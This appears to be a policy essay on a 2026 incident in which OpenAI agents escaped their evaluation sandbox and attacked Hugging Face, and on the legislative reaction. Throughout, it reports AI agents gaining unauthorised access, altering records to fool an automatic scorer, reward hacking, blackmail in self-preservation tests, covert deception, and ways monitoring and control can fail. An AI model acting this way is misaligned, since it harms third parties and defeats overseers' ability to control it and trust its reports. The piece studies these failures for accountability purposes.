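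Published accounts differ on the period the transcripts covered. In the full report, the researchers wrote that OpenAI had set the period as 26 June to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026) gave it as 7 to 13 July in a shorter post with the same title, as did Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The longer period is probably the formal one, because the full report gives OpenAI's reason for starting on 26 June, which is that a model first gained administrator access to the shared service that day. The shorter period better describes the evidence, since nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later.

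On either reading, the investigation left out the warning of 26 May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The longer period includes the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, but the agreed questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated. They also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. Six of the seven questions were about the models, their instructions and what the agents did. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed.

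Outsiders therefore checked much of what OpenAI said about its agents but almost none of what it said about its staff. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its findings, but it was advising OpenAI at the time.

### Casar's 23 questions and OpenAI's reply

House members began writing to OpenAI before most of these facts were public. The House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked how rigorously OpenAI secured and monitored its testing environments. On 10 August, Rep. Greg Casar and 28 other members sent a longer letter (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). It contained 23 numbered questions, many with several parts, and asked OpenAI to release its logs. The members wanted to know about "any potential negligence" as well as the technical details.

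One question concerned a decision OpenAI made before the incident. According to the letter, in February 2026 OpenAI released a model that it rated high risk for cybersecurity, without certain safeguards against misalignment prescribed by its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI justified this by saying that the model lacked long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. That same month, OpenAI acknowledged that it lacked robust tests for this ability.

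If the letter is accurate, OpenAI acted as if the model lacked an ability that the company could not measure well. It would then have used a gap in the science as a reason to do less, when the gap could equally have been a reason for caution. A company could defend that choice if it had other good evidence that the model was not autonomous enough to be dangerous, and the members' question gave OpenAI a chance to present such evidence.

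OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week after the deadline. It referred the members to its Black Hat talk, its August post, the outside investigation, and technical reports from Hugging Face and JFrog, the maker of the shared service's software. On 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient, listed nine unresolved matters, and asked for full answers by 15 September.

The table groups the main questions by whether they concern the models or the company. OpenAI's public reports count as answers because the company relied on them. The gaps come from Casar's September letter.

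| Subject | What the members asked | What they had learned by 2 September |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | What were the agents trying to achieve? | A detailed explanation, without the full task prompt and scoring incentives |
| Model behaviour | Did they reason about hiding their actions? | Yes, mainly from the automatic scorer |
| Model behaviour | How often had models reached the internet without permission? | Some cases in May and June, but no total |
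| Model behaviour | Has OpenAI found every unauthorised action? | No answer |
| Company decisions | Did OpenAI monitor the agents? | Chain-of-thought monitors did not cover the tests; no answer on reports of disconnected monitoring in earlier tests |
| Company decisions | When did it learn that models could get round their sandboxes? | An internal team saw signs in late May |
| Company decisions | How had it classified the models' risks, and were the required safeguards in place? | No answer |
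| Company decisions | Had it informed law enforcement or any government agency? | OpenAI named none |
| Company decisions | Would it guarantee that nothing similar happened again? | No answer |

OpenAI disclosed the most about how its agents had behaved in this one incident. It disclosed much less about how often models had done such things before, and about its decisions under its own safety policy. Without a count of such behavior over the past year, which Casar had requested, legislators could not tell whether OpenAI's models were typical, a question that bears directly on the shared claim.

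Some of Casar's demands were harder to meet. OpenAI had a good reason not to publish every log, because the message board held live credentials and working attack methods. The company also treated much of the agents' raw reasoning as commercially sensitive and let the outside researchers quote only thirty passages of it. Neither concern explains why OpenAI could not give a total or say whether it had contacted a government agency.

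No developer could honestly promise that nothing similar would ever happen again, because nobody knows how to train a model that never misbehaves. OpenAI could have said so and then stated what it would guarantee. It had already publicly committed to some specific measures, including monitoring the reasoning of its most capable models in tests that involve tools. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that a severe alert was a false alarm, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity. Congress can later check whether OpenAI kept a commitment of that kind.

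Casar overstated two points. He wrote that OpenAI had let testing continue after both the June and the July alerts, but after the 5 July alert the company repaired the shared service before resuming testing. He also wrote that agents altered records "to avoid detection", but didn't mention that the researchers had found that the target was the automatic scorer. He was right that the investigation's scope was narrow, and the researchers had described the same limits.

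The August letter also asked whether OpenAI's forthcoming models came from the same family as the models in the incident. OpenAI had said on 28 July that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. It disclosed in the technical report that a different research model had regained administrator access to the shared service on 19 July, during the attack on OpenAI's own systems. That model belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next product, though the company stressed that their later training differed. The July statement was accurate as worded, but it could have reassured readers more than the full facts justified.

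### The Senate and the decision to keep testing

In September, the questions focused more on decisions by OpenAI's managers. Senator Josh Hawley, who had called the continued testing reckless, also accused OpenAI of leaving important details out of its technical report, according to CyberScoop. Stanciuc reported that Hawley wanted answers to 16 questions, along with records of the company's policies and of how it had handled rogue AI activity. OpenAI did not respond to Axios's request for comment for *Scoop* (2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, also signed a letter that month.

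Records could answer questions that the published accounts leave open. OpenAI disclosed that staff on call had advised against stopping the run on 27 June, but it did not explain their reasons. It also did not say who approved the restart on 7 July, or whether that person knew about the message board. If the person knew, the restart looks like a deliberate risk to other companies' systems. If not, the fault lies more with how OpenAI shared information internally. The state of alignment research cannot show which is true. OpenAI wrote in August that it was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its response, so it may not have had a complete answer itself.

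Casar, Ramirez and colleagues asked the Speaker of the House to arrange hearings where the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. The Senate held a hearing on 30 September, the day before Hawley's deadline. Altman declined to attend, so senators could not ask him there about the restart.

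## Whether the problems are really unsolved and shared

OpenAI said that reward hacking was partly to blame for the attack on Hugging Face and that every leading model does it. Outsiders can check little of what OpenAI wrote about its own staff, but they can test other companies' models, and several groups have done so since 2025. Their results mostly support the claims that these problems are shared and unsolved. They also show that some models misbehave far more often than others and that developers can make misbehaviour much rarer. A company can therefore truthfully call a problem shared and unsolved and still be doing worse than it could.

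### How often different companies' models misbehave

Jack Clark told a House committee in June 2025 that every major developer's models behaved much as Claude had in Anthropic's blackmail experiment. He gave no rates, but Anthropic had published them a few days earlier in its study *Agentic Misalignment*. The study gave 16 models from several developers a harmless business goal and ran each through the blackmail scenario 100 times. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

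The researchers had deliberately closed off most other ways for the model to protect itself or its goal, so these rates do not predict what an AI office assistant would do. They do support Clark's point that the behaviour was not limited to Anthropic's models. Some models attempted blackmail much less often, however. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before they answer, often misunderstood the original scenario, so the researchers adapted it for them. In that version, o3 attempted blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%.

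Even allowing for the change of scenario, a gap that wide suggests that how developers build their models affects the behaviour, and that a company with a high rate might learn from one with a low rate. It is weaker evidence that anyone knows how to produce a low rate on purpose. A model may also score well because it recognises the test. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was real, it attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded the scenario was real, and in under 7% of those where it concluded the scenario was a test.

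A model that does well on one test may do badly on another. In their 2025 work on scheming, OpenAI and Apollo Research looked for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They found such actions in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Before any special training, OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of their tests, so its low blackmail rate did not mean it was generally honest.

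Research from 2026 is a better check on OpenAI's statement about reward hacking. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, counted how often models tried to cheat on its tests. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz gives the rates as 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face attack. At least half the time, Sol noticed the rule it was breaking and went ahead anyway. Every model the institute tested cheated to some degree, so OpenAI was right that the problem is shared. But OpenAI left out that its own models cheated consistently more often than Anthropic's.

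Legislators can't easily get such comparisons from the assessments that companies volunteer for. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each shared access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against the companies' countermeasures.

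That is good evidence that four competitors share a problem. But METR wrote that it had tried "not to invite salient comparisons between companies", and that it had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Any company could also have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information. These terms probably helped persuade four rivals to take part, but they also mean the public learns more about what the companies have in common than about which is doing worst. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) plots individual incidents by how deceptive the agent was and how far it knowingly went beyond its user's wishes. A count for each company on those two measures would help a legislator more than being told that every company has the problem.

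Anthropic's models have also entered other organisations' systems without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, all in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three cases in a search of about 141,000 transcripts, and a fourth after discovering that the search had missed some. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Only 9.2 million of those showed signs of internet access, and Anthropic used Claude to review them, so dividing four by 481 million would give a misleadingly low rate.

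These cases are less alarming than the Hugging Face attack, in which some agents recognised that they were attacking a real company. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, thinks the difference is partly luck. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he agrees that the problem isn't confined to one company, but he says this is because competition pushes all of them to underinvest in safety. Companies seldom give legislators that reason. If he is right, the companies share the problem partly because they have made similar spending decisions, and a scientific breakthrough is not the only thing that would help.

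### Large reductions without a solution

Developers can make a behaviour much rarer without solving the root problem. OpenAI and Apollo Research wrote a short set of principles that ruled out covert actions and strategic deception, then trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about those principles before acting. Across more than 180 test environments that differed from the training, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

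The researchers did not call this a solution, and only partly because of the remaining fraction of a per cent. After training, the models' reasoning more often included remarks that they might be in a test. When the researchers edited out these remarks, covert behaviour increased, so some of the improvement may disappear in real use. The researchers also warned that training against deception can teach a model to deceive more carefully. A test might not distinguish such a model from an honest one, since both would score close to zero.

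Anthropic reported a similar improvement in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic weakened a sandbox to see whether its models would exploit the weakness. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios and Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model, did so in 3.3%, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

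Nobody knows how much of the drop from 39% to 3.1% would carry over to real use, but it would be surprising if none of it did. A company that had achieved such a reduction could not excuse a return to the old rate by pointing out that alignment remains unsolved.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) adapts a document that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, first wrote for his colleagues. He considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Some sceptics suspect that companies call alignment unsolved only when they need an excuse. One researcher does not speak for a company, but Hubinger's document is some evidence against that suspicion because he did not originally write it for legislators.

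His distinction between current and future models also matters for Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. One limitation it listed was that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

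Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

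The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Their reasoning supports the claim that the problems are unsolved more strongly than the falling test rates do. If the risk is low mainly because the models cannot yet do enough damage, it will rise as the models become more capable unless alignment or safeguards also improve.

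### The safeguards OpenAI left off

Even if a problem is shared and unsolved, it may not explain a particular failure. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model working on ExploitGym would try to compromise computer infrastructure. OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt (its standing instructions) and harness (the software that connects it to its tools) that OpenAI uses in its products.

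Neither of these changes the model's weights. OpenAI's training had left its models with a tendency to go out of bounds, but in these experiments instructions and ordinary software suppressed most of it. However, OpenAI called the experiments preliminary in its technical report, and it named the ChatGPT harness in one passage but the harness of Codex, its coding product, in another. It wrote that the tendency "can" drop by this much, which may describe the best case, and did not give the starting rate with the figure. Even a hundredfold drop would leave some attempts, and with tens of thousands of agents running, a few might be enough to cause harm.

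OpenAI had a good reason to turn off the filter that blocks dangerous hacking tasks in its products, because nobody could measure a model's hacking ability with it on. Whether to include instructions to stay within bounds is less clear, because they might make a model more timid about the hacking it is supposed to do. But that concern does not apply to a monitor that only reads what the model writes. OpenAI also has an "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks risky actions before the first model takes them. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

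Before July, OpenAI already monitored its models' reasoning in many of its most advanced training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. It estimated that an alarm would have come more than a day before the breach, but that estimate is based on the monitoring in place by late August. By then, OpenAI had expanded its monitoring and, during its investigation, used hindsight to make the monitor better at finding these behaviours. The July version might have raised the alarm later or not at all. An alarm also helps only if staff act on it, and on 27 June they had received one from a different tool and let the run continue.

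Misalignment was therefore a cause of the attack, since agents that reliably kept to their task would not have broken into another company. But OpenAI could probably have prevented the attack without any advance in alignment, by extending protections it already used elsewhere to the runs that most needed them.

### The Princeton argument

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) go further in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They summarise their report for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, which examines the attack as a case of "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards for which the law can hold a company accountable. They write that a model's outputs reflect human processes and decisions, not any intent of its own. In their view, an investigation should start with the decisions of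 OpenAI's managers, who set the goals and the limits. Starting with the model's behaviour, they argue, risks "building the company's defense for it".

Nguyen and colleagues' timeline runs for 64 days, from the first warning on 26 May to 29 July, when OpenAI found a last copy of a model still running. OpenAI confirmed on 20 July that its models were involved, but according to the timeline it did not shut down the research models until 23 July or stop training and inference until 25 July. Unsolved alignment problems cannot explain that delay, because by then OpenAI only had to turn off its own computers.

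Nguyen and colleagues also write that there is no evidence that these agents were uncontrollable. The hundredfold drop supports this claim, but the agents' escape after the July repairs, through flaws that nobody had known about, counts against it. Isolation alone did not control the agents, but OpenAI had not tried combining isolation with the monitoring and instructions it used elsewhere, so the company cannot claim that they were uncontrollable.

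The argument is weaker where it reduces a model's behaviour to human decisions. OpenAI chose the rewards and is responsible for them, but nobody there decided that agents should attack Hugging Face. Models from other companies, with different managers and training, also cheat and deceive in tests. A developer can make every decision about a model's training and still not know how to get the behaviour it wants, which is what researchers mean when they call alignment unsolved.

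Their objection also applies better to "rogue" than to "misaligned". "Rogue" suggests an agent that no one is responsible for anymore, whereas "misaligned" describes a failure by the developer. A developer that knows its model is misaligned also has more reason to contain it. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites media reports that someone had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to such incidents. If those reports are accurate, the misalignment resulted partly from a risk that OpenAI chose to take.

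A company can also defend itself with the operational explanation that the Princeton authors prefer. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as a result of misconfiguration, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later walked the letter back, and Dario Amodei has accepted that the company could have handled it better. A legislator who believed the letter would have asked about one partner's network settings, but not about why Claude was willing to attack real systems.

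Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a fuller explanation, attributing the company's incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company said it had described both issues in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes about its models, so it could not easily claim that they came as a surprise. This suggests that investigators can ask about a model's behaviour without excusing the company.

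### Whether safeguards will hold against stronger models

Critics of the operational view accept much of its account of July. In a post on OpenAI's response, Mowshowitz wrote that monitoring alone could have prevented the Hugging Face incident and would have been the simplest way to prevent it. OpenAI describes monitoring, alignment and security as three safeguards that reinforce one another, but Mowshowitz considers alignment the one that matters and the other two a backup for when it fails. He expects the backup to fail too once models are capable enough.

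An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, gave practical reasons why monitoring AI models can fail. Monitoring software sometimes goes down, and people who receive too many false alarms stop reading them. More speculatively, a model might collude with the AI system monitoring it. Roon concluded that only aligning the model would ultimately work, but also called monitoring of models' reasoning "highly effective" with today's models.

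Monitoring during training could also make hacking harder to detect. If a developer stops every run in which a monitor catches an agent hacking and continues training on the rest, some of the remaining runs may contain hacking that the monitor missed. If those runs earn rewards, the training favours agents that hack without getting caught. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, publicly raised this concern with the company. Micah Carroll of OpenAI replied that staff were trying to be quite careful about it but that many details still needed work.

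Critics also point to an earlier case at OpenAI. Mowshowitz recounts that an internal model kept breaking out of its sandboxes, and that the company took it offline while it built new safeguards and trained it to follow its instructions better. In Mowshowitz's view, OpenAI did not address why the behaviour had arisen. OpenAI announced these measures a day before it revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Mowshowitz takes this sequence to show that stronger containment does not solve a problem created in training. The evidence for that is weak because, as Mowshowitz acknowledges, OpenAI had turned off the new safeguards for the ExploitGym runs, so the attack cannot show whether they would have worked.

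METR's work offers better support for the prediction. Its reviewers thought the risk at Anthropic was low mainly because capabilities were limited, and in its four-company report METR expected that rogue deployments could plausibly become much more robust within months. Still, nobody has shown that safeguards must fall behind. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models, and it is already paying for more protection. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's estimate that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

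The Princeton paper better explains what went wrong at OpenAI in July, but its critics are more convincing when they doubt that fixing those faults will be enough. Even if the critics are right, a company that expects its safeguards to fail against a stronger model can delay training that model. In August, for example, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment.

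## How companies used the unsolved problem to ask for rules in 2026

During 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly asked for regulation on the grounds that a company can hold back its own training run, as OpenAI did in August, but not a competitor's. Saying that a problem is unsolved and that every developer has it can soften the blame for an accident, but it can also justify a law, because restraint by only the most careful developers is not enough.

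### From voluntary testing to binding rules

In March 2025 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wanted companies to volunteer their models for government testing in exchange for protection from dozens of state AI laws, according to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025). By June 2026 Altman was proposing mandatory testing on Capitol Hill, but without requiring the government to approve models in advance, according to Leodex's *Sam Altman pitches post-development AI regulation to Capitol Hill*.

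That month OpenAI also published a blueprint for a federal law on "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the blueprint specified pre-emption, under which federal law overrides state law, far more fully than the methods for measuring risk or the institutions that would assess it. Most of those methods and institutions did not exist, and policymakers would have to build many of them.

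Part of this gap was unavoidable, because nobody had invented a reliable test for deception that OpenAI could specify. But Congress can override state laws with a single vote, while the tests may take years to develop. A law that followed this pattern could therefore remove existing protections long before it supplied new ones.

Anthropic went further eight days later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared advanced models to aircraft and proposed that qualified outsiders test each one for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. Quartz (2026) reported that the rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development.

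Amodei also explained why Anthropic had previously focused on transparency laws. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so an early law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He thought that "now the risks are clearly here", and his main example was the threat Claude Mythos Preview posed to cybersecurity.

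This account is hard to reconcile with his Senate testimony of July 2023, in which he asked for safety tests that every new model would have to pass. It fits much better with Jack Clark's answer in 2025 that mandatory outside checks were "too early". It also leaves a difficulty unresolved, because Mythos Preview's hacking ability was good evidence that the danger had arrived but did not help anyone test whether a model would escape human control.

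With federal legislation stalled, OpenAI turned to the states. In July, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) presented state laws as a route to a national standard. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026) reported that the company was lobbying for safety laws "that the industry can live with". But the approach OpenAI endorsed in Illinois included mandatory outside audits, which pleasantly surprised Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode.

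On 9 September OpenAI asked for binding national rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) urged Congress to pass them before it adjourned. He wanted common tests, independent assessments and incident reports. He also wanted the law to make developers monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and demonstrate that their safeguards worked. If a model broke through another organisation's security and reached protected systems or data, the developer would have to notify that organisation promptly in writing.

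Lehane cited two technical uncertainties. The first was how to align and monitor AI systems. OpenAI was still looking for solutions, and he wrote that "technical work inside individual labs will not be enough". The second was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems independently build a series of ever more capable successors. He said this was not happening yet, but that AI was already speeding up some of the research, and he asked governments to develop common ways of measuring how close it was.

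He did not mention the Hugging Face incident, but it gives some idea of what his proposals would achieve. A duty to notify would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI told the public the day after it realised its agents were responsible. But a duty to monitor might have made a large difference if it covered internal tests, because OpenAI had not extended its chain-of-thought monitors to the ExploitGym runs.

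Lehane's post described an alignment test before deployment only as a step that OpenAI had introduced for its own model, Astra, although *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed mandatory tests among OpenAI's requests. In June, Amodei had proposed a power to block releases, but Lehane did not ask for one. He wanted governments to set "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop, but did not say who would enforce them.

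### The call for a slowdown

In the same month, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned with a public warning about losing control of AI. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that within days Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed that development needed to slow. OpenAI representatives also told reporters that they had discussed a pause with other developers, including Anthropic and Google.

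Before the executives made this proposal, the signatories of a letter of 4 September, posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), had called on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework that outsiders could verify. They wanted the laboratories to work together until progress on alignment and safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for more capable systems. The unsolved problem would then be the reason for the slowdown and also determine its length, but developers have no agreed measure of when alignment has caught up.

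Amodei turned the idea into a legislative proposal in a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. He also wanted the government to be able to block risky training, whereas in June he had asked only for power over the finished model. He still opposed a general pause, but proposed that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, so that evaluators could first look for misalignment.

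### The New York City Council hearing

Altman had declined to attend the Senate hearing of 30 September, but five days later OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sent representatives to a New York City Council hearing. The council was considering bills from its Speaker, Julie Menin, that would require companies to disclose information about their AI tools, require third-party approval for AI systems in the city, and give whistleblowers a share of the fines companies pay for breaking the law. The hearing lasted more than ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026).

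*NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) listed the companies' witnesses: Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations; Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models; Alice Friend, who directs policy on AI and emerging technology at Google; and Shane Cahill, Meta's director of AI policy and legislation. SpaceXAI responded to a subpoena, but the Speaker's office did not expect it to send anyone.

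Menin asked each of them to quantify the risk in the worst case. Dwyer answered, "I don't know", and added that it did not matter whether the chance of a catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". She said developers should not train a model unless they could make an extremely strong case that it would stay under human control. Menin called the response "flippant at best". Dwyer repeated that the commitment to safety was what mattered.

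Stan (2026) reports in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that the other three companies could not put a number on the risk either. Graham told the council that Anthropic welcomed "smart regulation" and that companies had to "work relentlessly to do the science of mitigating the risks".

Dwyer's "I don't know" was probably honest, since nobody has a reliable method for calculating such a probability. But the size of the risk matters, because a council has to weigh the burden of requiring outside approval against the harm it might prevent. Menin could have asked for something OpenAI was able to count, such as how often its models had left their sandboxes without permission.

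The rest of Dwyer's answer was more useful to the council than a percentage would have been. If OpenAI should train only models for which it has an extremely strong case, councilmembers can ask to see that case for the models it is training now, and ask which outsiders have accepted it. The standard is demanding. METR's reviewers judged that Anthropic's August risk report, for example, fell well short of it.

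Jumaane Williams, New York City's Public Advocate, asked the companies which guardrail they would "push back the hardest" against, and why. His question implied that lawmakers should aim for that guardrail, according to the Public Advocate's *NYC Public Advocate Questions A.I. Industry Leaders About Dangers and Safeguards* (2026). The question is useful for finding out what a company would find costly, but a company may also resist a rule because it would not work.

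Three former employees also testified. Coxon came voluntarily, but the council used subpoenas, a rare step, to call Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Coxon thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control" and that Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. These are personal judgements, and the gap between them suggests that a figure from Dwyer would have settled little.

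Kokotajlo's testimony dealt more directly with the technical problem. He said that developers were already poor at noticing misalignment and would get worse, and he called the field "more like psychology than engineering". He feared that a company would believe it had solved the problem when it had only applied "duct tape that will fall off later". As evidence, he cited the agents that attacked Hugging Face after earning reasonable scores on their alignment tests.

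He agreed with the companies that the problem was unsolved, but his conclusion undermines some of their proposals. If alignment tests can miss a swarm of agents, a law requiring a model to pass them may offer false reassurance. His example is strong evidence that good scores are not enough, though it does not rule out better tests or other safeguards.

Coxon and Turner also criticised decisions that the companies could have made differently without any advance in alignment. Coxon said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore". Turner had opposed a Google contract with the Pentagon that he said contained no restrictions on "killer robots or mass spying". He sent 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight measures to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive. Hassabis passed the proposals to two policy executives,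 but by Turner's account Google signed the contract before the executives had finished evaluating them.

### Why the companies asked for rules

The executives may have believed what they said. Coxon, Kokotajlo and Turner had no reason to help the companies they had left, yet they considered the danger at least as serious as the executives did, so the companies did not invent it for commercial purposes. The proposed rules would also constrain the companies. Amodei asked the government to take the power to stop his own company's products. Lehane wrote that a recent jump in capabilities had led OpenAI to support some bills it had not previously endorsed.

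When the Associated Press asked the companies about their motives, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had been calling for regulation for several years. It had, but for part of that time it mainly wanted disclosure rules. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, noted that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models and said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". The pause is better evidence of sincerity than any essay, because it sets a company back against its competitors.

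ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press analysis, offered a less flattering explanation. It concluded from interviews with experts and former government evaluators that the companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and could use Coxon's resignation to present themselves as the cautious leaders of the market.

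The unsolved problem makes this explanation more plausible. While there is no agreed test for misalignment, whoever writes the first one will have great influence over what counts as safe, and the developers hold the most advanced models and the incident records. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported a dispute of this kind in September. OpenAI and Anthropic used similar language about danger but disagreed about who should check their work. OpenAI was the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Democrats, safety groups and Anthropic feared that the talks would let the industry police itself.

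David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, made the charge more bluntly, calling Amodei's plan for pacing AI development "regulatory capture", Axios reported. The term means regulation that serves the companies it is meant to control. The usual argument is that large companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin smaller rivals. Sacks himself says the calls for a slowdown are fearmongering by a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

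The thresholds in Anthropic's June proposal count against the usual form of the argument, because they would exempt most start-ups. Lehane also wanted the rules to cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, and he replied to the wider charge by pointing out that those laboratories already set most of their own rules. He argued that public standards and independent verification would reduce their power. This is a good answer if the assessors are independent, but a weaker one if the developers write the tests and choose who runs them. Critics who fear that outcome can, unlike Sacks, ask for stricter rules instead of none.

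Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, has a different objection. She told the Associated Press that the debate had returned to existential risk at the expense of dangers "that exist today", such as military AI systems that already help to kill people. In her view, talk of unproven threats is more comfortable for Silicon Valley than talk of surveillance, warfare, hacking incidents or the environmental effects of data centres. Legislators have limited time, and questions about future systems are less awkward for a company than questions about contracts it has already signed.

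Her criticism fits some of the companies' statements better than others. Lehane asked for rules on hacking incidents and endorsed a California bill to protect children who use chatbots. Both concern present harms, but he did not discuss military use or surveillance. Amodei's June essay covered autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, job losses and the effect of data centres on energy prices. At the New York hearing, it was a former employee, Turner, who raised Google's Pentagon contract.

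### Whether such messages move legislators

The warnings had not produced a binding federal law by early October. President Trump dismissed the fears as a "hoax", and in late September he signed an agreement with the companies on voluntary steps. The agreement largely lets the companies police themselves, Izaguirre wrote. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the warnings as running into "political intransigence in Washington".

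Legislators did act in some places, but it is hard to tell why. OpenAI endorsed four California bills on 9 September. According to Stanciuc, Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two of them the day before, so the public endorsement cannot have prompted those signatures, though private lobbying may have played a part.

Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on an AI bill that would override state laws. Rep. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually did. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan said the announcement of Mythos's cybersecurity abilities motivated her. This is one legislator's explanation, and she cited a demonstration of what a model could do rather than an admission that nobody could align it.

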